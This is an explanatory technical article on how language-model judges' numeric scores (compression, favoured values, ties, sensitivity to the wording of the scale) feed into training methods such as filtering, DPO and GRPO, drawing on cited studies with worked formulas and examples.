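# How quirks in language model numeric scoring carry over into models trained on those scores

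## How do a language model's scores become training data for another model?

A large language model can grade text by returning a number when given a question, an answer and grading instructions. Since about 2022, developers have used these scores to train other models to write. The practice is called AI feedback or LLM-as-a-judge, among other names. Its main attraction is its low cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) estimated that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. But model scores cluster in a narrow part of the scale, and some numbers appear far more often than others. The scores also change when someone rewords the scale, and they depend on the order and length of the answers.

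The *judge* is the model that grades, and the *student* is the model that learns from the grades (papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy). The student has an *inherited distortion* when its behavior changes because of a habit of the judge rather than the quality the judge was meant to measure. Whether this can happen depends first on the formula through which the judge's scores affect the student's weights, since some formulas cancel a given habit completely while others pass it on in full.

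### What a judge returns

In pointwise judging, the judge reads one answer and gives it a *rating*, a number on a stated scale such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one without using a scale.

A judge's pairwise choice or rating can be hard, meaning a single answer, or soft, meaning it reflects the probabilities the judge gives to different answers. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a developer can read those probabilities as well as the chosen token. For pairwise choices, Lee and colleagues compared the judge's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2", which gives a label such as 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second. For ratings, a developer can use the probabilities to calculate an *expected score*, the average of the possible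 ratings weighted by the probability of each. If a judge puts 20% on 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, the expected score is 7.1, while the most probable rating is 7.

Much recent work replaces the single overall rating with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The judge gives a yes or no on each criterion and a few lines of code add up the verdicts. In its simplest form, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, the score is the share of criteria that the judge marks as passed:

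$$\text{score}=\frac{v_1+v_2+\cdots+v_m}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of criteria, and $v_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not. Most variations concern the weights. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives each criterion its own weight and normalizes the sum so that a perfect answer scores 1. A medical project, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), queries the judge once per criterion and also allows negative weights. Small groups can afford to try these methods. *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 in judge costs for 50 training steps, on prompts averaging 7.44 yes/no criteria each.

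Some researchers dispute the convention of adding up points. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality, much as examiners do with test questions of unequal difficulty. Some rubric methods also still use a rating. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives a single mark from 1 to 5, so any habit it has with five-point scales still affects the mark.

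### One answer, from prompt to weight update

In an early, simple case that first appeared in 2023, Lee and colleagues trained a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family to summarize Reddit posts, with another small PaLM 2 model as judge. The judge's prompt asked for a score from 1 to 10, "with 1 being awful and 10 being a perfect SUMMARY", and ended with the post, the summary and the word "SCORE:". The researchers used the judge's probabilities for the ten possible scores to compute an expected score, then rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, an expected score of 7.1 becomes about 0.36.

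That number went into REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. A value model runs alongside the student and estimates the reward that the text so far is likely to earn. If the estimate was 0.20, the summary did better than expected by 0.16, and the update pushes up the log-probability of each token in the summary in proportion to that surplus. The estimate, and so the surplus, varies somewhat from token to token. Because the judge gave one number for the whole text, the update pushes up good and bad phrases alike. If the estimate had been 0.50, the same score of 7.1 would have led the update to make the summary less likely.

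Human raters preferred the trained student's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. Developers no longer use this exact recipe, but they still prompt a model for a score, compare the score with a baseline, and use the result to weight the update to the student's token probabilities.

### Four uses of a score

In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) treats converting judgments into training signals as a separate design stage, and argues that the result of training depends on this stage as well as on the optimization method. A developer has four main options for turning scored answers into training signals.

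The simplest method is to filter the answers by score, for example by keeping only those rated 8 or higher, and fine-tune the student on what remains. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists such filtering among the main uses of scoring models. The scores aren't used after filtering, so an answer rated 8 is treated the same as one rated 10, and an answer rated 7 is discarded.

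Another option keeps only the order. Of two answers to one prompt, the one with the higher rating becomes "chosen" and the other "rejected", and together they form a *preference pair*. (Two equal ratings are a *tie* and yield no pair.) Many students have learned in this way from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers with ratings from GPT-4. The usual mathematics for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden quality and that the better one wins with a probability that depends on the gap:

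$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the hidden quality of answer $y$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A quality gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

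One can fit $r$ itself to the pairs, which produces a *reward model*, a model that predicts scores or preferences and can then score new answers. Or one can skip that step. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, writes the hidden quality in terms of the student's own probabilities and trains the student on the pairs at once. For a single pair the loss is

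$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_w}{q_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{q_l}\right]\right)$$

and training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs. Here $p_w$ is the probability that the student, given the prompt, assigns to the chosen answer, and $p_l$ the probability it assigns to the rejected one; $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the probabilities of the same two answers under a frozen reference model, normally the student as it was before training; and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how tightly training holds the student to that reference. Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. The loss falls as the chosen answer pulls ahead of the rejected one.

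The judge's ratings do not appear in this formula. At the first step the student and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has the same weight, $\sigma(0)=1/2$, whether the judge rated the answers 9 and 2 or 7 and 6. Later the weights differ, but only because the student already separates the two answers better in some pairs than in others.

Developers can reintroduce the size of the gap as a *margin*, the amount by which the chosen answer should beat the rejected one. The simplest margin is the difference between the two ratings. A developer may use it to select pairs, for example by dropping any with a gap under 2, or build it into the loss. A method called MMPO builds it into the loss and, according to Song, replaces the binary label "chosen wins" with a graded target.

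The last option is to use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The reward can come directly from the judge, as with the Reddit summaries, or from a reward model trained on the judge's output. Liu and colleagues explain that developers train reward models either on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, which constrains only the differences between scores, or on ratings with a squared error, $(\hat{s}-s_\theta)^2$, where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's rating and $s_\theta$ is the model's prediction. With squared error, the reward model is trained to reproduce the judge's scale, including its quirks.

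For the reinforcement learning itself, a common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The student writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, each answer $i$ gets a reward $R_i$, and its *advantage* is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{s},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely and those of answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion, with a limit on how far one update can go and usually a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rewards of 6, 7, 7 and 8 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

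*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of current practice. The student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers technical questions that another model wrote from roughly 100,000 scientific documents. The judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, receives the answer, the source passage (which the student is not given) and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. It returns points for each criterion, with partial credit, in a machine-readable format. Code then adds the points and divides by the maximum. If the code cannot parse the judge's reply, the answer scores zero.

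If the judge gives an answer 6.5 points out of 10, its reward is 0.65. The student has written 32 answers to that question. If their rewards have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the answer's advantage is about 1.29. This is its reward minus the mean reward of the other 31 answers, divided by the standard deviation. Leaving the answer itself out of the mean only multiplies the advantage by 32/31. Every token of the answer receives the same advantage. With 64 questions per step, the judge scores 2,048 answers for each update.

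On unseen questions, the share of rubric points rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. The same judge graded both training and test, so the rise reflects both better answers and answers better fitted to this judge. Accuracy on GPQA Main, a set of science questions with fixed answers, rose from 25.2% to 33.9%. That gain is harder to attribute to fitting the judge, though it comes from a single training run.

### Which changes of scale drop out

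Imagine that a judge's ratings change while the answers stay the same. Every rating might go up by 1 (a shift), or double (a uniform stretch), or change unevenly in a way that still keeps the order, as when 6, 7, 8 becomes 6, 7, 10. The formulas settle which of these can reach the student:

| Use of the score | Shift | Uniform stretch | Uneven change that keeps the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | matters | matters | matters if a text crosses the cut |
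| Preference pairs, order only | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Margin equal to the rating gap | no effect | matters | matters |
| GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation | no effect | no effect | matters in groups of three or more |
| GRPO without the division | no effect | matters | matters |

The pairs row follows directly, because pairs keep only the order of the scores. This also holds for a reward model if the pairs have hard labels. Soft labels, such as 60/40, reintroduce the judge's degree of confidence.

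*MO-GRPO* (2025) gives a two-line proof for GRPO. Replacing each reward $R_i$ with $aR_i+b$, where $a>0$, changes the mean from $\mu$ to $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation from $s$ to $as$. Subtracting the mean then cancels $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $a$. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this on real weight updates. They kept groups of answers fixed, rescaled and shifted the rewards (for instance, tripling them and subtracting 2), and found that the updates kept almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9995, where 1 means identical directions.

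An uneven change in scores can alter the advantage of an answer whose own score stayed the same. With rewards of 6, 7 and 8, the middle answer has an advantage of 0. Raising the 8 to 10 lowers that advantage to −0.39, so the student learns to avoid the middle answer. Huang and colleagues observed this effect when they had one judge score the same groups twice. A different score for one answer shifted the advantages of the whole group. Groups of two are an exception. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that standardization then preserves only which answer scored higher. The scale of the scores therefore has no effect on GRPO, just as it has none on preference pairs.

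Some methods don't divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this division gives questions unequal weight. Its proposed variant, Dr. GRPO, uses the plain difference $R_i-\mu$, which also appears in the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A shift in the scores still cancels, but a stretch now makes every update larger. A compromise is to divide by one number for the whole batch of prompts. *ViRA* (2026) proves that this removes a stretch only if the stretch is the same for every prompt. If the judge spreads its ratings widely on poems and narrowly on code, the poems have more influence on training.

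The cancellation also applies only to the final total. If one answer meets a criterion worth 3 points and another meets a different criterion worth 2, the first scores higher. Doubling the weight of the second criterion reverses the order, and no later standardization can undo that. *MO-GRPO* proves this in general for sums of several rewards.

A judge that scores every answer one point too high can spoil a filter with a fixed cut-off but doesn't affect the other uses. Score compression, where the judge uses only a narrow part of the scale, is harmless to pairs and to standardized GRPO as long as the compression is even and the ratings still differ. Whole-number ratings often don't differ after compression. For example, answers worth 6.8 and 7.2 both get a 7, so their order is lost. A favoured value, a number that the judge gives far more often than the texts warrant, acts as an uneven change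 of scale and affects margins and GRPO. An extra point for long answers is not a change of scale, because it raises some answers and not their rivals, and it can affect every use in the table.

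## What patterns do the scores themselves show?

Researchers have measured each of these habits under fixed prompts, and the habits do not always occur together. A judge that gives every whole number from 71 to 79 equally often compresses a 0–100 scale but favours no value within that range. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern when Llama-3.3-70B rated the negativity of campaign ads from 1 to 9. The model favoured two values near opposite ends of the scale, giving most ads either a 1 or an 8. Both habits produce ties. Disagreement between repeated ratings of the same text is a separate matter, since a judge that gives every text a 7 is perfectly consistent.

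### Compression toward the top and toward the middle

Language models that rate chatbot answers tend to give scores near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a public collection of paired chosen and rejected answers. They had 12 models rate each answer on its own from 1 to 10. Chosen answers often scored above 8, and rejected answers averaged only slightly less. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model built for judging, gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with. The scores may also be close partly because a rejected answer need only be a little worse than the chosen one.

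When the material spans the full range of quality, ratings can instead shift toward the middle from both ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score clock drawings, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0, for a drawing unrecognizable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. GPT-5 rated 57 of the 97 true 0s as 1, and 60 of the 100 true 5s as 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet compressed the scale even more. GPT-5 was still within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, so this usual measure of agreement doesn't reveal the compression. Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised the share of 5s that GPT-5 scored correctly from 22% to 52%, but the share of 0s only from 35% to 41%.

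Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 avoiding the ends of the scale rather than being unable to tell the levels apart, partly because it does give some 5s. But it gave a 5 to 26 of the true 4s and only 22 of the true 5s, which suggests that it can't tell a 4 from a 5. The low end of the scale supports their interpretation better. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the true 0s and only two of the true 1s, so it does distinguish between them, yet it still scores most of the true 0s too high.

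Errors in human scores can also make a judge appear to compress the scale when it doesn't. An essay that a human happened to underrate is more likely to land in the "weakest" group, and even a perfect judge will score it higher than the human did. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, shows how much this can matter. On practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, marked from 0 to 1,000, 12 judges averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Sunkavalli then tested judges on four sets of English essays that two trained people had each marked. Grouping the essays by the first person's marks and comparing the judges with the second person's removes the false appearance of compression. All 11 judges in this test still compressed the scale on two of the sets, but the compression disappeared on the third and reversed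 on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives.

The clock study has no second human score, but an image model trained on the same labels offers a rough comparison. It made errors toward the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. Noisy labels would affect both models, so they probably explain only part of GPT-5's pattern.

Compression is also easy to confuse with severity. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with ratings from workers experienced in the relevant occupation, on a nine-point scale where 7 or more means acceptable. Claude Opus 4.7 rated answers 3.23 points lower than the workers on average. If an offset like this were uniform, it would matter only when scores were compared with a fixed cut-off. GPT-OSS-120B had an offset of only 0.12 points, but its ratings spread 83% as widely as the workers' and clustered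 near the cut-off. The share of answers it judged acceptable was 17 percentage points higher than the workers' share. Llama-3.3-70B gave everything nearly the same score and ranked only 5.1% of the pairs that the workers ranked.

Newer judges are often severe as well. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rate seven collections of essays, dialogues and answers on ordered levels. All three judges gave lower levels on average than the human raters on six of the seven collections. On essays by language learners, the judges matched the human level on only 14% to 30% of the marks, while a human rater matched the other raters' average on 51%.

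### Favoured values and ties

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated news summaries from 1 to 100 in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024). Their 64,000 ratings peaked at 90 and 95, with smaller peaks at other round numbers, and almost none fell between 1 and 60. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when three recent models rated 15,406 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available numbers. Multiples of five made up 74.7% of the ratings from Nemotron-3-Nano, 95.9% from Qwen3.5-9B and 99.6% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

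Counting the distinct numbers overstates how finely a judge distinguishes, because a number it used once counts as much as one it used thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore also calculate an effective number of levels:

$$D=\frac{1}{p_1^2+p_2^2+\cdots+p_K^2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of values on the scale and $p_k$ is the share of ratings that fall on value $k$. The sum in the denominator is the probability that two answers drawn at random receive the same rating. A judge that used all $K$ values equally would have $D=K$. The three judges had between 7.0 and 9.9 effective levels on the 0–100 scale, and between 3.3 and 4.2 on a 1–5 scale. The 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many values but gave two to three times as many effective levels.

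A single favoured value can produce many ties. If a judge gives one number in 60% of its ratings, then by the same formula at least 36% of randomly drawn pairs will tie (0.6 squared), however evenly the judge spreads its other ratings.

Training usually depends on comparing answers to the same prompt, which often resemble each other and are harder to separate than pairs drawn from a whole collection. The tables in Girrbach and colleagues can be used to estimate how often such answers tie. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B rated the chosen answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and higher or equal in 92.6%, so 42.5% were ties. For InternLM2.5 20B, 69% were ties. On a 1–10 scale, ties fell to 27% for Llama and 34% for InternLM. Ties can still be common on a wide scale, however. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 tied 66.5% of similar answers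 on a 0–100 scale because it used only about 20 different numbers.

### Does alignment training cause the crowding?

Part of the preference for round numbers probably comes from how often they appear in ordinary text. Licht and colleagues point out that "25 percent" appears about 5 million times in Dolma, a public collection of training text, compared with about 1 million times for "24 percent" or "26 percent". But that does not explain why so many judges give an 8 when the scale has only ten values.

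*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests alignment as another explanation. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers align it by training it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Earlier research had found that alignment makes a model's output less varied, and Sato and colleagues suspected that it does the same to ratings. They compared four small open models (Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2, with 7 or 8 billion parameters) before and after alignment.

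The models did three jobs: rating translations in seven language pairs, rating corrections of grammatical errors in English and Japanese, and rating how difficult words are in nine languages. The scale ran from 0 to 9. Each model rated each item ten times, and the average became its score. As their measure of numerical bias, Sato and colleagues used kurtosis, which is high when most scores sit in a sharp peak and a few lie far away:

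$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4-3$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the scores, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a bell curve 0. The effect was largest for English-to-German translations, where the aligned models put most of their scores close to 8. The human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48.

| Model | Kurtosis before alignment | Kurtosis after | Correlation with human scores before | Correlation after |
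|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2 | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Sato and colleagues conclude that alignment increases numerical bias. Their full results support this more strongly for grammar than for translation. Kurtosis rose in all 12 combinations of model and grammar dataset, but in only 15 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair. Gemma and Mistral account for 12 of those 15. For Nepali and Sinhala, kurtosis rose only in Gemma. The researchers suggest that these languages appear less often in alignment data.

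Two further points somewhat weaken the case that alignment causes crowding. The unaligned models follow instructions poorly, and as Sato and colleagues acknowledge, their varied ratings may be close to random. Kurtosis also does not detect every kind of crowding. A judge that gives half the texts a 1 and the other half an 8 uses just two numbers, yet its scores have a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. Alignment is therefore a likely cause of crowding onto a single value in some models, but the study does not show how far this holds for larger or newer ones. The aligned models also usually agreed better with people, which is a reason not to go back to unaligned judges.

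The study also compared three remedies on the English–German translations and the English grammar data. The simplest was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0, it always picks the most probable one. Higher temperatures reduced the crowding, but agreement with the human scores was best at the models' default temperatures, 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the others.

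Distribution calibration reweights the ratings after they are sampled. Each rating $y$ gets a weight proportional to $q(y)/p(y)$, where $q(y)$ is an estimate of how often human raters give that number and $p(y)$ is how often the judge gives it, so an overused 8 counts for less. On the translations, this cut Mistral's kurtosis from 52.9 to 3.4, but its correlation with the human scores fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Llama's correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.38 on the translations but fell from 0.18 to 0.02 on grammar. The method also needs human scores, and many developers use a judge to avoid collecting them.

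Changing the score range in the prompt worked best overall. With a scale of 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 9, kurtosis on the grammar data fell for all four models, and the correlation rose for three of them, including Mistral, where it went from 0.25 to 0.33. On the translations, however, Gemma did best with a scale of 1 to 100. Sato and colleagues call this method heuristic, and a developer would have to search for the right range for each model and task.

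### The same text, rated again

Girrbach and colleagues also had each judge rate every answer ten times, at a temperature of 0.7, and counted how often a rating matched the judge's most frequent rating for that answer. Ratings matched 70% to 80% of the time for the most consistent judges, including Qwen2.5 70B and the larger Selene, but only 40% to 50% of the time for Prometheus-v2 7B and Llama 8B. The average ratings of chosen and rejected answers are so close that a one-point change can easily create a tie or reverse the order of a pair.

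Pairwise judges also give inconsistent verdicts when run repeatedly. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Its Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.563, below the 0.8 that researchers commonly ask for. Stureborg and colleagues found an alpha of 0.587 between repeated samples of GPT-4's ratings of news summaries, lower than the 0.659 between different human experts.

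Noise from repeated scoring matters more when the texts are similar. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, repetition accounted for 7.8% of the variance in scores, a standard deviation of about 43 points on the 1,000-point scale, while differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7%. The noise looks small partly because the essays were chosen to cover a wide range of marks. Several answers from one student to one prompt usually differ much less, so the same noise would make a larger share of the comparisons between them unreliable.

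Setting the temperature to 0 removes much of the variation. Sunkavalli attributes between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats to the temperature of 0.7, depending on the judge. The ratings don't become more accurate, however. When Qwen3 checked summaries for factual errors, Haldar and Hockenmaier measured an accuracy of 79.2% without sampling and an average of 79.4% for single sampled runs. A majority vote over three runs reached 80.6%. The three methods ranked in the same order for the other two judges, with larger gains from voting. This makes sense if the variation between samples reflects real uncertainty about the rating, since that information is lost at temperature 0.

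### What the expected score recovers

The expected score keeps some of that uncertainty without repeated sampling. The answer from the earlier example had an expected score of 7.1. Here it is next to a second answer with the same most probable rating:

| | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Most probable rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 7 | 7.1 |
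| Answer B | 35% | 55% | 10% | 7 | 6.75 |

A developer who reads only the most probable rating sees a tie between A and B and must drop the pair. With expected scores, A beats B by 0.35. A judge also gives some probability to tokens that aren't on the scale, so the developer divides each valid rating's probability by the total for all valid ratings. Licht and colleagues stopped their scale at 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens, which makes the probability of a 10 awkward to read.

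Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, state the advantage of expected scores as a theorem: two probability distributions can give the same single rating but different expected scores. Expected scores lose information too, though. A judge that splits its probability equally between 6 and 8 gets the same expected score, 7, as one that puts all its probability on 7. *TrustJudge* combines expected scores with a finer scale, which reduced conflicts between Llama-3.1-70B's ratings and its pairwise choices from 23.32% to 14.89%. Conflicts include cases where two responses got equal ratings but one won the pairwise comparison, so some of this improvement is a drop in ties.

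Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran the broadest test of accuracy in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They compared the mean of the judge's distribution, which for ratings is the expected score, with its mode, the most probable answer. They tested four judges, three judging formats and five sets of answer pairs with known winners, each with and without written reasoning. The mean was more accurate in 92 of the 120 combinations. When judges rated answers one at a time without reasoning on RewardBench, a standard collection of such pairs, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

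Nearly all of that gain comes from breaking ties. A tie earns half a point in this test. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the right answer 72% of the time. Breaking those ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4 percentage points. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points. The judge's probabilities therefore contained information about which answer was better that was lost when only the most likely score was kept.

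Writing out reasoning before the rating weakens the effect. Once a judge has written "the answer misses the main point", its next token is almost certain to be a low number. The rating probabilities then depend on that reasoning and no longer reflect the judge's uncertainty about which reasoning to write. With ratings rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distributions was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The mean is then close to the mode, and its advantage over the mode on RewardBench shrank from 4.0 to 2.3 points. Averaged over the four judges, leaving out the reasoning improved results by 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 points with the mode.

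Weighting scores by probability can help less when a model is confident, even without any reasoning. Licht and colleagues compared two Llama models whose ratings of anxiety about immigration both clustered at 6. The 70-billion-parameter model put so much probability on its first choice that weighting did little to spread its scores. Weighting spread the 8-billion-parameter model's scores much more.

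Averaging sampled scores does not improve agreement with human ratings on every scale. OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's token probabilities, so Stureborg and colleagues estimated its expected score by averaging ten samples at a temperature of 1.0. On a 1–5 scale, this raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.339 to 0.397, but on a 1–10 scale, averaging lowered it from 0.428 to 0.389.

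## How much do scores depend on the way the scale is written?

A judge's scoring quirks may change when its prompt is edited, for example to widen the scale from 1–5 to 0–100, list the best level first, or add a scored example. In experiments, edits like these change which texts score higher than others, as well as shifting or stretching the ratings. Preference pairs and standardized GRPO cancel a uniform shift or stretch, but they can't cancel a change in ranking.

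### The range of numbers

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, moved a five-point scale along the number line. Small open models rated the coherence of news summaries from SummEval, a collection with human ratings, on scales of 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. A judge that merely added 1 to every rating would keep the same rank correlation with the human ratings on all four scales. The actual correlations varied widely:

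| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

The judges' preference for certain scores probably explains part of this. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama judge gave mostly 4s, while Qwen2.5-7B leaned toward 2. The effect also depends on the material being scored. On BiGGen-Bench, a set of chatbot answers to varied tasks, the Llama judge's correlation stayed between 0.336 and 0.361, and the larger Qwen judge's stayed between 0.489 and 0.517.

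*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of widening the scale. Six judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 5,497 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The researchers converted all scores to a 0–1 range and computed an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when they differ in level or in order. Averaged over the judges, the correlation between a judge's own scores on the three scales was 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for MT-Bench's chatbot answers. Mistral-7B reached only 0.479 on MT-Bench. Some of this disagreement is ordinary noise, because the judges ran at a temperature of 1. The study didn't repeat the scoring on a single scale, so it can't separate that noise from the effect of the scale.

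The range of numbers on a scale can also affect the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences each. The scales ran from 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. After all ratings were converted to the 1–7 scale, changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by 0.19 points on average and by 0.93 at most. For sentiment, the average change was 0.06 points.

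Most of the toxicity effect came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which the judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. On the other three scales, the average shift was only 0.07. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the judges read the zero in the middle as "neutral" rather than as a midpoint. A judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0 is rating it halfway up the scale. Longer prompts that described the levels reduced the error.

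### Is there a best range?

The two studies seem to disagree about which scale works best. Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students rate 150 of the items on every scale, and compared the students' average with the judges' average. Agreement was highest on 0–5 (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a smaller average error on the finer scales, with 0.44 points for 0–1 and 0–100 compared with 0.55 for 1–7 and −3 to 3.

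The two studies treated fractions differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractional scores on every scale, so a judge could distinguish as finely on 0–5 as on 0–100. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked for whole numbers on the two coarser scales and compared the scores with averages of 10 or 15 human ratings. Even a perfect judge restricted to whole numbers would miss such averages by about a quarter of a point. One of the coarser scales was also the troublesome −3 to 3 scale, so the advantage of the finer scales comes at least partly from rounding and from the problems with that scale.

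The studies also differ in the scales their human raters used. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's raters always used 1–7, while the students changed scale along with the judges. The students agreed with one another least on 0–10, so a judge may look worse on that scale partly because the human scores were less reliable.

The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is small and does not hold on every benchmark. On pairs of sentences rated for similarity, 0–100 did best (0.928 against 0.905). On MT-Bench, which most resembles the answers that developers score for training, 0–10 did best (0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5), though from only 25 items. These results give little support for a universal rule. Developers who accept only whole numbers have a separate reason to prefer a wider range, because it makes ties rarer, but neither study counted ties between answers to the same prompt.

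### Subtracting a smaller model's habits

Fujinuma's remedy for the range effect, contrastive decoding, relies on the fact that models from one family often favour the same numbers. A smaller relative of the judge, called the assistant, shows which numbers those are. For each possible rating $k$, the method computes

$$\log p_{\text{judge}}(k)-\lambda\log p_{\text{assistant}}(k)$$

and picks the rating with the highest result. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the judge gives 50% to a 4 and 40% to a 3, while the assistant gives 80% to a 4 and 10% to a 3. With $\lambda=0.5$, the 4 gets −0.58 and the 3 gets 0.24, so the method returns a 3.

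This raised the average rank correlation between Qwen2.5-14B's scores and human coherence ratings across the four ranges from 0.392 to 0.438. It also narrowed the differences between ranges, since the lowest correlation rose from 0.313 to 0.398 while the highest barely changed.

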